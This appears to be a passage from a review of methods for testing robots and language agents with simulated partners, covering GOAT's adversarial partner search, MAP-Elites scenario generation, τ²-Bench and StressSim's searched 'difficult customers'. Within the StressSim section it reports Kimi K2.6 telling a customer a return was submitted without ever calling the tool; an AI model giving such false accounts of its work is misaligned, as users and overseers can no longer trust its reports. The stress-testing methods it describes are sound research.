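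More recent work on physical assistance has better data. Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, simulate people whom a robot helps to stand up or lifts and carries. Their discriminator learns from motion capture of six real participants, with twelve recordings per task. It judges pairs of successive body positions and speeds, so it can take some account of how a movement unfolds. The simulated person's reward has three parts:

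naturalness + w₁ × variety + w₂ × progress on the task

To vary the simulated person's behavior, the researchers give it four random numbers at the start of each episode and reward it for moving in ways that let another network infer those numbers. Different numbers then lead to different timing or posture. When generating training examples for the robot, the researchers also vary how much force the person's joints can exert.

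The force limits are the most relevant part for unusual users, because they let a tester simulate someone with weak legs even if none of the six participants had them. But limiting force wouldn't simulate a tremor, and the discriminator would discourage shaking if it had been trained only on people without tremors.

Ban and colleagues use the model to train robots, not to search for failures. They keep only successful interactions as examples for the robot, so the training data leaves out people whom the robot's scripted controller failed to help.

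In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead build diverse disabilities into the simulated people whom a household robot assists. Designers who do this don't need a naturalness score to decide whether a disabled partner belongs in the test. Cao, Wang and colleagues also want robots to respect people's self-esteem and leave them chances to practise. A robot that takes over every task could fail by those standards even if it gets a perfect score for the housework.

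### Searching a frozen model of cooperative partners

A search does not need to score each movement if it chooses among partners that a trained program can already produce. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Overcooked with a method called GOAT.

GOAT extends GAMMA, an earlier method based on a variational autoencoder. As *CooT* (2025) explains, this network's encoder condenses a recorded game into a few numbers that represent the partner's strategy, skill or style. The decoder turns such numbers back into actions. Giving the decoder new numbers produces new partners, including blends of the recorded ones. The recordings can come from programs or people.

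GAMMA picks the numbers at random, while GOAT looks for numbers that cause trouble for the agent in training. Chaudhary and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on 100,000 games between simulated partners, then froze it. Each round of GOAT has five steps:

1. A small network called the adversary turns 16 random numbers into 16 new ones.
2. The frozen decoder uses the new numbers to control a partner.
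3. The partner plays with a copy of itself, and also with the agent.
4. The adversary learns to increase the partner's score with its copy minus its score with the agent.
5. The agent learns to score more with the partner.

Because the decoder never changes, the adversary can only choose from behaviour that the decoder already produces, and can't train a partner to sabotage the game in new ways. A penalty and fixed limits also keep it from choosing numbers too far outside the range used in training.

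One of Chaudhary and colleagues' own experiments contradicts their claim that this guarantees valid, cooperative partners. When they set the adversary only to minimise the agent's score, it concentrated on one group of poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The decoder could evidently produce a useless partner even though it was trained on cooperative games.

The regret objective does not reward the adversary for such a partner. Under this objective, the adversary switched between several kinds of partner as the agent improved. The resulting agent also did better with a cloned human player in the one kitchen where the researchers compared the two objectives.

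### The partner's score with itself

True regret compares the agent with the best response to the partner. GOAT instead compares the agent with a copy of the partner, which avoids training a new best response for every partner. The copy may be a poor substitute if the two players need to do different things.

In the fire task, suppose the agent always takes the extinguisher and the partner takes it with probability p. The agent and partner succeed together with probability 1 − p, and two copies of the partner succeed with probability 2p(1 − p).

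| Partner takes extinguisher (p) | Success with the agent | Success with a copy | GOAT's estimate of regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GOAT would select the partner at p = 0.75 and miss the completely predictable partner at p = 1, with whom this agent always fails but a better agent would always succeed. The error should be smaller in Overcooked, where players can see each other and respond, but GOAT could still miss a partner who is excellent at one job and needs someone else to do the rest.

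A cook might be such a partner if a tremor sometimes makes them take an unintended step or drop an onion on the wrong counter. Two such cooks might score 60 points together, while one of them could score 140 with a patient agent and 80 with the current one. The true regret is 140 − 80 = 60, but GOAT's estimate is 60 − 80 = −20, so the search would pass over this cook.

The search would probably never find a partner with a tremor, because the decoder learned from simulated partners and nothing in their training produces one. Recordings of real players would help only if some of those players had tremors and the autoencoder preserved what was distinctive about their play.

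### GOAT with real players

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people online. Each played six rounds, one with GOAT's agent and one with each of five other agents. The study used Counter Circuit and a harder variant, Multi-Strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make soup from tomatoes or onions and so have more to agree on.

In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT's agent scored 38% more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from the scores of GAMMA and an agent trained with a varied population. The researchers think all three were close to the best possible score.

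The statistical tests deserve some caution. Forty people each played one round with each agent, giving about 40 games per agent, yet one reported p-value is around 10⁻¹⁸⁰. A difference measured over 40 games would have to be more than a thousand times its standard error to produce that value. The analysis probably treated many observations from the same game as independent. The 38% gain may well be real, but its p-value doesn't show how certain it is.

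The result also doesn't show that people behave like the partners GOAT found, since varied practice alone can improve an agent.

Newer methods get good results without a hostile search. The agent in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* scored highest on average with clones of human players in the five original kitchens. The comparison did not include GOAT, so it is unclear which method is better for training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* also learns a generative model of partners, but uses it to prepare a response to each strategy. A hostile search still has an advantage for testers who want to know where a finished agent fails, because it looks for failures directly.

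### Filling a grid with different failures

Some failures require both an unusual scene and unusual behavior from the person. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a robot that puts a pot back on the stove after the cook has emptied it. This goes well in the user study, but at home the stove is further from the sink, and one day the cook forgets to pour out the boiling water. The robot exceeds its motors' limits while reaching across with the full pot, and drops it.

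Quality-diversity search varies the scene and the person together and collects many different failures. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) applied it to shared control of a robot arm. A user steers the arm with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The robot guesses which bottle the user wants and helps by moving towards it.

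Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how imprecise a user could be, or how close together the bottles could stand, before the robot failed. Finding the single worst user would not answer this, because that user would push the joystick the wrong way throughout, which is easy to predict and unlikely to happen. They described each scenario by the positions of the bottles and five numbers for the user. The ideal path is a straight line to the bottle, and each number sets how far one point on that path is shifted sideways, up to 5 cm.

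They then set up a grid. One axis is the distance between the bottles, in 25 intervals. The other is the user's total deviation, √(d₁² + … + d₅²), in 100 intervals. Each of the 2,500 cells holds the scenario in which the robot took longest to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the grid:

1. Simulate 100 random scenarios and put each in the cell that matches its measurements.
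2. Pick a stored scenario at random and change it slightly.
3. Simulate the new scenario and find its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or the robot took longer than in the scenario already there.
5. Repeat until 10,000 scenarios have run.

The search keeps any scenario that fills an empty cell, even if the robot did well in it, because changing that scenario later may lead to a failure that the search could not have reached otherwise.

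Random sampling is much worse at covering the grid because it rarely produces a nearly perfect user, for whom all five deviations must be small at once. If each deviation is random, the total stays below 1 cm in only about one scenario in 19,000, so a search with 10,000 scenarios will often contain no such user. An ordinary optimiser, by contrast, keeps returning to the kinds of failure it has already found.

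| Search method | Cells filled: bottle distance and user's rationality | Cells filled: bottle distance and user's deviation | Cells filled: the same, with three bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22% | 48% | 42% |
| Ordinary optimiser | 25% | 39% | 35% |
| MAP-Elites | 63% | 63% | 57% |

### The bottle behind the bottle

Many of the failures were predictable. If the bottles were close together and the user strayed far from the ideal path, the robot went to the wrong one. But the grid also contained failures with users who steered almost perfectly. In these scenes one bottle stood directly behind the other, and the user wanted the one at the back. The robot stopped at the front bottle, although the user was still steering towards the other.

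Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this failure to the robot's cost function, which fell when the arm came close to any bottle. As the arm passed the front bottle, the robot assigned a probability of nearly 1 to that bottle being the goal, and its movement then cancelled out the user's. When they removed the part of the function that caused the drop, the robot reached the correct bottle.

The user model also contributed to the failure. The simulated user pushed the joystick less hard as the arm approached the next point on the path. Pushing as hard as possible would have freed the arm, so a real person could finish the task, but only by working against the robot. The search therefore found a real design fault but made its consequences look worse than they were.

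The same search revealed a weakness in a different assistant, which averages the user's and the robot's movements. This assistant hit an obstacle when a nearly perfect user steered towards one side of it and the robot towards the other. Earlier theoretical work had predicted this weakness. The first assistant avoided such collisions because it used the joystick input only as evidence of the user's goal.

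### Making the search cheaper

Many shared tasks take minutes, rather than the seconds needed to reach for a bottle. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which a person sticks labels on three packages while a robot stamps them. They can't work on the same package at once, so the robot tries to predict which package the person will go to and picks another.

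To avoid simulating thousands of these tasks, Bhatt and colleagues trained a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict the outcomes. It first predicts where the person and the robot will move, then how long the task will take and where the scenario belongs in the grid. The search fills a provisional grid with these predictions. The researchers then simulate some of the scenarios, store the results in the real grid, and use them to retrain the network.

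The table gives the total of the objective values stored in all cells after 10,000 simulations. Higher totals mean fuller grids with worse failures, but totals can't be compared across columns.

| Search method | Shared control | Labelling, by package spacing and wrong guesses | Labelling, by robot's path length and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
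| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| Surrogate model | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate model with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

MAP-Elites changes scenarios at random, whereas CMA-MAE learns which changes improve the grid. Nikolaidis explains that CMA-MAE also gradually lowers the credit for returning to a cell, so the search explores a promising region for a while before leaving. This helps when many failures look equally bad because the robot ran out of time in all of them.

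Only 2 to 4% of the surrogate's predictions were in exactly the right cell, but most were fairly close, which was enough to keep the simulated scenarios varied. The method saved computing time in the labelling task but not in shared control, where simulation was already quick.

The surrogate model did no better than CMA-MAE when the search could vary the person's speed and rationality as well as the positions of the packages. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that small changes in the person affect the outcome much more than small changes in the scene, which makes their effects harder to predict. If so, surrogate models help least with searching over human behaviour.

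Better searches can also find failures in parts of the grid that weaker searches leave empty. In shared control, MAP-Elites found no failures with a nearly perfect user and widely spaced bottles, but both surrogate methods did. A designer who had seen only the MAP-Elites grid could have concluded that those conditions were safe.

### Failures recreated with a real robot

A simulated failure may come from a flaw in the simulator. Bhatt and colleagues' search found several such flaws, including package positions that the real arm could reach but the simulated one could not. They corrected these flaws during development.

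Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of their failures on a real arm with joystick inputs. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios from the labelling task, with a person copying the simulated person's movements while a camera tracked their hand:

| Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late guess | The robot headed for the package that the person also wanted, then had to go all the way back to another one |
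| Wrong guess | The robot slowed down because it expected the person to go elsewhere, but lost little time |
| Awkward reach | The robot guessed correctly, but its arm came close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, and it had to plan a new route |
| Shared last package | Both worked smoothly until only one package was left, and one had to wait |

These demonstrations show that the robot does respond this way to the scripted movements, but not how often people would make those movements without a script. Bhatt and colleagues explain that a study of unscripted behaviour would need very many participants, because the failures are rare, and would have to protect the participants from unexpected robot movements.

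A search that looks only for slow scenarios can also miss fast but dangerous ones, because a robot can finish its task and still break a safety rule. *HRIBench* (2026), a newer set of tests for robots that work with people, separates failures by the human's role. When the human was an intruder who disrupted the task, robots often carried on with their original plan and came unsafely close to the person.

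### A tremor on the grid

Fontaine and Nikolaidis don't consider whether a user is typical, so they don't exclude a person with a tremor for being rare. But their model can't describe such a person, because five points along a path that takes several seconds can represent a hand that wanders but not one that shakes several times a second.

The grid would also hide part of the difference. A user who is 2 cm to the right at all five points and a user who is 2 cm off to alternate sides both have a total deviation of about 4.5 cm. If the bottles are equally far apart, the two users belong in the same cell, and MAP-Elites keeps only the one who delays the robot more.

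When Bhatt and colleagues vary the person's speed and rationality, they also limit both so that an unrealistically slow or irrational person doesn't cause the delay. This makes sense if the aim is to find faults in the robot, but the limits may exclude someone who moves slowly because of a tremor. They found broadly the same failures as with a fixed human model, and they attribute this to the limits.

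A designer can fix these problems without collecting new recordings, by adding the strength and speed of the shaking to the scenario and using one of them as an axis of the grid. With strength as the axis, the grid would show how strong a tremor the robot can handle at each distance between the bottles. But the designer has to think of tremors first, and can't add an axis for every condition. With 25 intervals per axis, two axes give 625 cells and four give 390,625.

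Nikolaidis proposes combining this kind of grid with learned models of human behaviour, so that the search varies a few numbers that summarise a person's strategy, rather than varying individual movements. That would make the partners more realistic, but the search would again include people with tremors only if the model had learned from them.

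## Simulated users as partners of language agents

A customer who calls a support line shares a task with the agent who answers. The agent knows the procedure and the customer has the broken device, but neither can see what the other sees. Developers usually test language agents for this kind of work with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the customer. The instructions are in ordinary English, so a tester can change the simulated user's policy by editing them.

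*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the cooking game into a similar task. It divided the kitchen between two language-model agents, gave only one of them the recipe and let them exchange messages. GPT-4o finished 94% of the simplest tasks but only 4% of those that needed the most cooperation. The game tests both players, whereas a customer-support simulation tests only the support agent, so the tester also has to check whether the simulated customer plays its part properly.

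### A phone with two faults

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) models telephone support as a Dec-POMDP, in which each player has private observations. Both players have tools, which are functions they can run to look something up or change it. In one task, a customer, John Smith, has had no service for several hours. His phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose.

| Part of the model | In this task |
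|---|---|
| State | the company's records, the phone's settings, and a log of everything said and done |
| Agent's actions | send a message, or use one of 13 tools, such as looking up a customer |
| User's actions | send a message, or use one of 30 tools, such as switching airplane mode on or off |
| Observations | the result of a player's own tool, or the other player's message |
| Reward | 1 if the phone has service at the end, otherwise 0 |

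Only one player acts per turn. In the published example, the agent finds the account of the simulated user, Smith, and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. Smith checks the phone, which shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. He answers only what the agent asked, so the agent doesn't yet learn about the SIM card. Smith turns airplane mode off and still has no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card and tells him to reinsert it, and service returns. The exchange takes 14 messages and five tool calls.

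At the end, a program checks the phone's connection and scores the agent 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of how polite the agent was.

Another program builds the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the tool calls that repair it and a check that the repair worked. Combining faults from 15 groups gives 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues use 114. The program also confirms that the listed repairs solve each task and that no smaller subset of them would.

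The tasks vary the user's policy much less than the phone's state. Some describe the user as a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones, others as a 64-year-old retired librarian who worries that restarting the phone will delete her photos, and the rest give no description. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. When the user had no description, agents did about as well as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving out the personality doesn't make the user easy to work with.

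### Reasoning errors and coordination errors

An agent can fail because it doesn't know how to repair the phone or because it can't get the customer to do it. To tell these apart, Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a user, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of every tool, including those on the phone. In John Smith's case, the agent sees both faults in one result and repairs them without sending a message.

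If N is the success rate without a user and D the rate with one, then 1 − N is the share of tasks that the agent fails even with full control, and N − D is the loss from having to guide someone. The table adds the reported losses to the reported success rates to get N:

| Model | With a user (D) | Without a user (N) | Failed with full control | Lost by guiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 52% | 48 points | 18 points |
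| o4-mini | 42% | 67% | 33 points | 25 points |

o4-mini was better at working out repairs but lost more when somebody else had to carry them out. In a further condition, the agents had to guide a user but received the complete list of correct tool calls. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so a lack of knowledge was also holding them back in the ordinary test.

The subtraction is an imperfect measure of coordination failure. The written summary tells the agent what the customer would count as a repair, which the agent might otherwise have to find out. The loss also varies with task length. It was 30 to 40 points for short repairs but under 20 for long ones, because agents with a user already scored close to zero on repairs of more than seven steps and could not fall much further. The comparison also counts any mistake by the simulated user as a coordination failure, whoever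 caused it.

### Mistakes by the simulated user

Barres and colleagues had two people read each of 200 conversations and mark where the simulated user broke its instructions, misused a tool or sounded unnatural. They called a mistake critical if it made the task impossible, for example if the simulated user asked for something that contradicted the customer's goal.

| Domain | Conversations | With a critical mistake | With any mistake |
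|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 40% |
| Telephone support | 50 | 6% | 16% |

The airline and retail domains come from an older benchmark in which the user can talk but has no tools. The customer's situation exists only in the written instructions, so the language model playing the customer has to remember it and avoid inventing more. In telephone support, the user gets the facts from the phone by using tools. The user must report what the tools return, may use a tool only when the agent asks, and performs one action at a time. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to these limits.

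The overall difference between retail and telephone support is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Critical mistakes occurred in six conversations against three, a difference that chance could easily produce. The domains also differ in more than the user's tools. Giving tools to airline or retail customers would test the tools' effect directly, but Barres and colleagues hadn't yet tried it.

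Some mistakes remained. *InfoPO* (2026) rewrote the telephone user's instructions after an analysis of its failures. The new version tells the user not to hang up early. If the goal is an "excellent" connection speed, a test result of "good" isn't enough.

These mistakes also affect the estimate of coordination errors. If 6% of conversations were impossible to complete, up to 6 of GPT-4.1's 18 lost points could be due to the simulated user.

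Restricting the user also has a drawback. A customer who uses tools only on request will never change five settings before calling or press a button the agent didn't mention. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model the gap in understanding between an expert and a novice.

### Scores in late 2026

The loss of about 20 points applies to models from the spring of 2025. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent ranking, had JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 tied for first, each succeeding in 99.1% of tasks with a simulated user. Removing the user could raise these scores by less than one point. The scores also suggest that critical mistakes by the simulated user have become rare in this test, since no agent could reach 99% if 6% of the conversations were impossible to solve. *τ³-Bench*, an extension by Sierra, the company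 behind τ²-Bench, corrected faulty tasks in all three domains after outside audits.

The extension also adds a harder banking domain, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. When the domain launched, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* with 51.3%. When Sierra gave agents exactly the documents they needed, success at launch rose only to 40%, so much of the difficulty lay in understanding the rules and acting on them. The low scores therefore aren't evidence that agents still struggle to guide people.

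Sierra's voice test changes the partner more. The simulated callers interrupt, and a tester can set their patience and tolerance for silence. With clean audio and no interruptions, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks, depending on the provider. With interruptions, accents, background noise and a poor connection, they completed 26% to 38%. Because the callers' way of speaking and the sound quality changed together, these figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

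### Searching for a difficult customer

An agent that scores 99% with obedient customers may still fail with one who mentions an important condition late or changes their mind. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces StressSim, a method that searches for such customers automatically. It holds the agent and the task fixed and changes the user's policy, as the searches in the cooking game did.

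The simulated user has three parts, all run by a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano. A tracker records which of the customer's goals are complete. A planner decides what the customer should do next, and a writer turns that plan into a message without seeing the rest of the conversation. The search changes only the planner's general instructions, which cannot include facts about the task. The search can therefore instruct the customer to reveal details late, but it can't give the customer a different order number.

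Each version of the instructions receives a score:

score = −(share of the task's parts that the agent completed) − β × (1 if the conversation is invalid, 0 if it is valid)

Sharma and colleagues set β to 5. A valid conversation in which the agent achieves nothing scores 0, and one in which it completes everything scores −1. An invalid conversation scores −5 at best, so it always ranks below a valid one.

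A conversation is valid only if it passes two checks by language-model judges. The first requires the customer to state or confirm every piece of information the agent needs before the agent supplies it. The second requires the customer to keep pursuing the assigned goal, sound natural, avoid contradictions and excessive repetition, and not obstruct progress once the agent has reasonably clarified matters.

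These conditions deal with both problems from the earlier searches. The information check works somewhat like requiring a competent partner, because no agent can return an item the customer never names. The behaviour check replaces the comparison with human motion, but it relies on a judge's idea of a plausible customer instead of recordings.

The search runs separately for every task:

1. A language model writes several versions of the planner's instructions.
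2. Each version controls the user in a conversation with the agent and receives a score.
3. The search keeps the valid versions with the highest scores.
4. The language model reads what happened in those conversations and rewrites the instructions to make them harder for the agent.
5. The new versions go back to step 2, until the search has used 20 conversations.

### How far success fell

For the final test, Sharma and colleagues collected five valid conversations per task, on 50 tasks from each domain. They mainly report the estimated chance that an agent would succeed four times out of four. A task counts as 1 if all five conversations succeed, 0.2 if four do, and 0 otherwise. The results for retail were:

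| Agent | Simulated user | Success in one conversation | At least one success in four | Four successes in four | Valid at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ordinary | 0.588 | 0.788 | 0.320 | 0.960 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | found by search | 0.384 | 0.668 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ordinary | 0.480 | 0.704 | 0.296 | 0.960 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | found by search | 0.332 | 0.632 | 0.112 | 1.000 |

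The rate of success in all four conversations fell by 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rate of success in a single conversation fell by 35% and 31%. Requiring four successes in a row magnifies any loss. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time manages four in a row 66% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time manages it only 41% of the time. The stricter measure suits a company whose agent has to work for every customer, but the single-conversation rate better shows how much harder the customers became.

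The search largely preserved the customers' goals. Sharma and colleagues measured goal preservation by the share of conversations that were valid at the first attempt, and they report that this share fell by no more than 10% in any setting. It rose in the two retail cases above.

The column for at least one success in four attempts helps to show whether the customers were fair. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it implies that in at least two-thirds of the tasks the agent succeeded at least once. Those customers were therefore competent partners, because the agent could complete the task with them, though unreliably. The remaining tasks are harder to judge because Sharma and colleagues didn't train or look for a best response to each customer. For instance, the retail rules allow only one exchange per order, and a customer might share all the information but mention a second item only after the exchange.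 A careful agent would have asked beforehand whether there was anything else, so whether the failure was avoidable depends on how this customer would have answered.

The starting scores are surprisingly low. Barres and colleagues reported 74% for GPT-4.1 on retail tasks in 2025, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 48% here with an ordinary user. Sharma and colleagues ran all agents at low reasoning effort to save money, but that can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before answering. The small model playing the customer may have made the tasks harder even with the ordinary user. The drop from one user to the other is still informative, since the same model played both, but the scores themselves are a poor guide to how often these agents would fail in a shop.

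### Customers the search missed

StressSim's search misses some customers who are harder for the agent than those it finds. In MultiWOZ, a test about booking trains, hotels and restaurants, Gemini 3.8 Flash's chance of four successes fell from 0.916 to 0.620 with the customers the search found, and to 0.160 with a hand-written type of customer who asks for services the agent can't provide. Sharma and colleagues object that such customers more often produce invalid conversations. That was true with the other two agents, but with Gemini 98% of the conversations were valid at the first attempt.

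The instructions also transferred poorly between agents. Those developed against GPT-5.4 nano worked fairly well on Gemini 3.8 Flash, lowering its chance of four successes from 0.320 to 0.184. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.264 and 0.304 with customers developed against the two other agents, compared with 0.296 with an ordinary one. A developer who changes the model would therefore have to repeat the search. A fixed collection of difficult customers avoids this and allows comparisons between agents, but it could miss the new model's weaknesses.

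### Who made the mistake?

Some of the published conversations show clear faults in the agent. In one, a customer wants to return a kettle and a keyboard from an order but keep a pet bed. Kimi K2.6 confirms the items, says it has submitted the return and gives a refund amount, but it never uses the tool that submits returns. The customer is anxious and asks for many confirmations, but these requests don't explain the false report.

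Another failure depended on both the agent and the simulated user. After booking a restaurant for Sunday, the simulated customer asked for a time after 16:45 on Monday without saying that this was for a train. GPT-5.4 nano should have asked what the customer meant, but it moved the restaurant booking to Monday. It announced the change, and the customer went on to discuss the train without objecting. Many real customers would have noticed the mistake, and the agent could then have fixed it. A simulated user that doesn't object when the agent acts against its goals can therefore make the agent look less reliable than it would be with people.

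Sharma and colleagues checked the judges by having two people label 100 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On overall validity, the judges' kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.84 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.84. The judges were stricter than the people about whether the customer had supplied all the information, so an unfair conversation is less likely to count as a failure by the agent.

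People and judges used the same written rules, though, so their agreement doesn't show that customers talk this way. In one published example, a customer says "chef's knife ready" while exchanging an office chair. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) directly compares simulated users with people.

### Editing the inputs instead

A tester can also leave the user's behaviour unchanged and damage the information that reaches the agent. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes one fixed edit before a task begins, either to the user's request, the procedures the agent should follow, the context carried over from earlier conversations, or the description of a tool. The edit removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error, which gives 12 kinds of edit. A language model checks that the goal is unchanged and that the task is still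 solvable.

Of the four edits, only the edit to the request changes the partner. It changes what the user says at the start but doesn't adapt to what the agent does, so it differs from a search over customers like StressSim's, where a planner chooses each message based on the agent's last reply. The other three edits resemble the unusual states in Knott and colleagues' kitchen tests.

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and 26.4% on Toolathlon, which has long tasks across several software applications. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell by 5.7% on APEX-Agents and 12.6% on Toolathlon. Its loss in single conversations with StressSim's customers was larger, at 31%. This is expected because StressSim searches for this agent's weaknesses, but the tasks and reasoning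 effort differed too much for a direct comparison.

The most harmful edit depended on the benchmark. In Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage. In APEX-Agents, errors in the procedures did slightly more damage than several other edits. A test that changed only the request would therefore have missed the main weakness in APEX-Agents.

When an edit removes necessary information, a simulated user will supply it if the agent asks, so the agent's main task is to notice the gap. In one example, it had to calculate how much value an acquisition would create:

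(buyer's multiple − purchase multiple) × earnings = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

Xu and colleagues removed the buyer's multiple from the earlier conversation. The agent could have opened a slide deck that still contained the number, or asked the user, who would have provided it. It did neither and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, which is the purchase price. Xu and colleagues examined all 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an edited task despite having completed the unedited version. In 27, the agent never said that anything might be wrong.

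*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with less informative users by removing part of each reply after the simulated user had written it, leaving the task and reward unchanged. These agents served such users no better than agents trained with users whose replies arrived complete. Mixing the two kinds of user, or introducing the harder ones gradually, didn't help either. The missing parts included information that the reward depended on, so the agents, like those trained with a saboteur, may have had little to learn from because nothing they did could earn the reward.

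## Whether failures found with a partner model occur with people

An agent that fails with a simulated customer may not fail with any real customers. The failure is a false alarm if no person would do what the simulated customer did. Testing with a partner model can also miss failures. If people do things that the model never does, an agent can pass every simulated conversation and still fail in use.

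To rule out a false alarm, a tester needs to find only one person who behaves like the model at the moment that matters and with whom the agent fails, but to rule out misses, the tester would have to know everything that people do. False alarms often arise because people adapt. For example, people stepped aside for the self-play cook that kept running into the cloned proxy. Similarly, a person could have freed the robot arm by pushing the joystick harder than the simulated user did.

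### The same 165 tasks with people and simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people with 31 language-model simulators in the role of customer, using the same 165 airline and retail tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. Three people attempted each task and then rated the agent in a survey.

Simulators were wordier, more polite and more uniform than people, and most gave more information at the start. GPT-4o is one example:

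| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of plan or alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer returns an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only a name and a ZIP code, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. In the same role, GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

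The agent failed in 36.4% of conversations with people. It failed less often with most general-purpose simulators, in as few as 22.2% of conversations. It failed more often with four models fine-tuned to behave like people or to simulate users. The researchers think this happened because these models were bad at following the task instructions, in which case many of the extra failures would be false alarms.

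Telling the partner model to act more realistically did not solve the problem. In a 50-task trial, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Averaged across levels of task difficulty, the gap between its success rates and people's grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

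Simulators were also lenient when answering the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than people did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed.

People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check counted as failures. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. However, the disagreement doesn't show whether the people or the check were right, because a customer can't see the company's database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, and some of the benchmark's tasks have known faults.

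### Differences between groups of people

A simulator may match some people better than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers first tested how much the choice of simulator affects the agent's success rate. On all 115 retail tasks in the benchmark, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who compared scores from different simulators could mistake this difference of nearly 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

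The human study used three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. This selection set the average simulated success rate at 50%. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but the rates differed more within individual levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%. The average gap across levels was 15.1 points, much of which cancelled out in the overall average because the errors went in opposite directions.

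Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about one time in three, so some of these tasks may have been possible with the simulator too. Selection is less likely to explain the gap at the 60% level, where chance could have moved a task's measured rate either way.

All groups did tasks from the same set, so selection can't easily explain the differences between them either. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

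| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Across all ages, the difference between the two American dialects was significant even after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers' tasks and 33.4% of the other group's, but that group had only 22 people. The researchers recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences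 between the groups.

### Different reasons for failure

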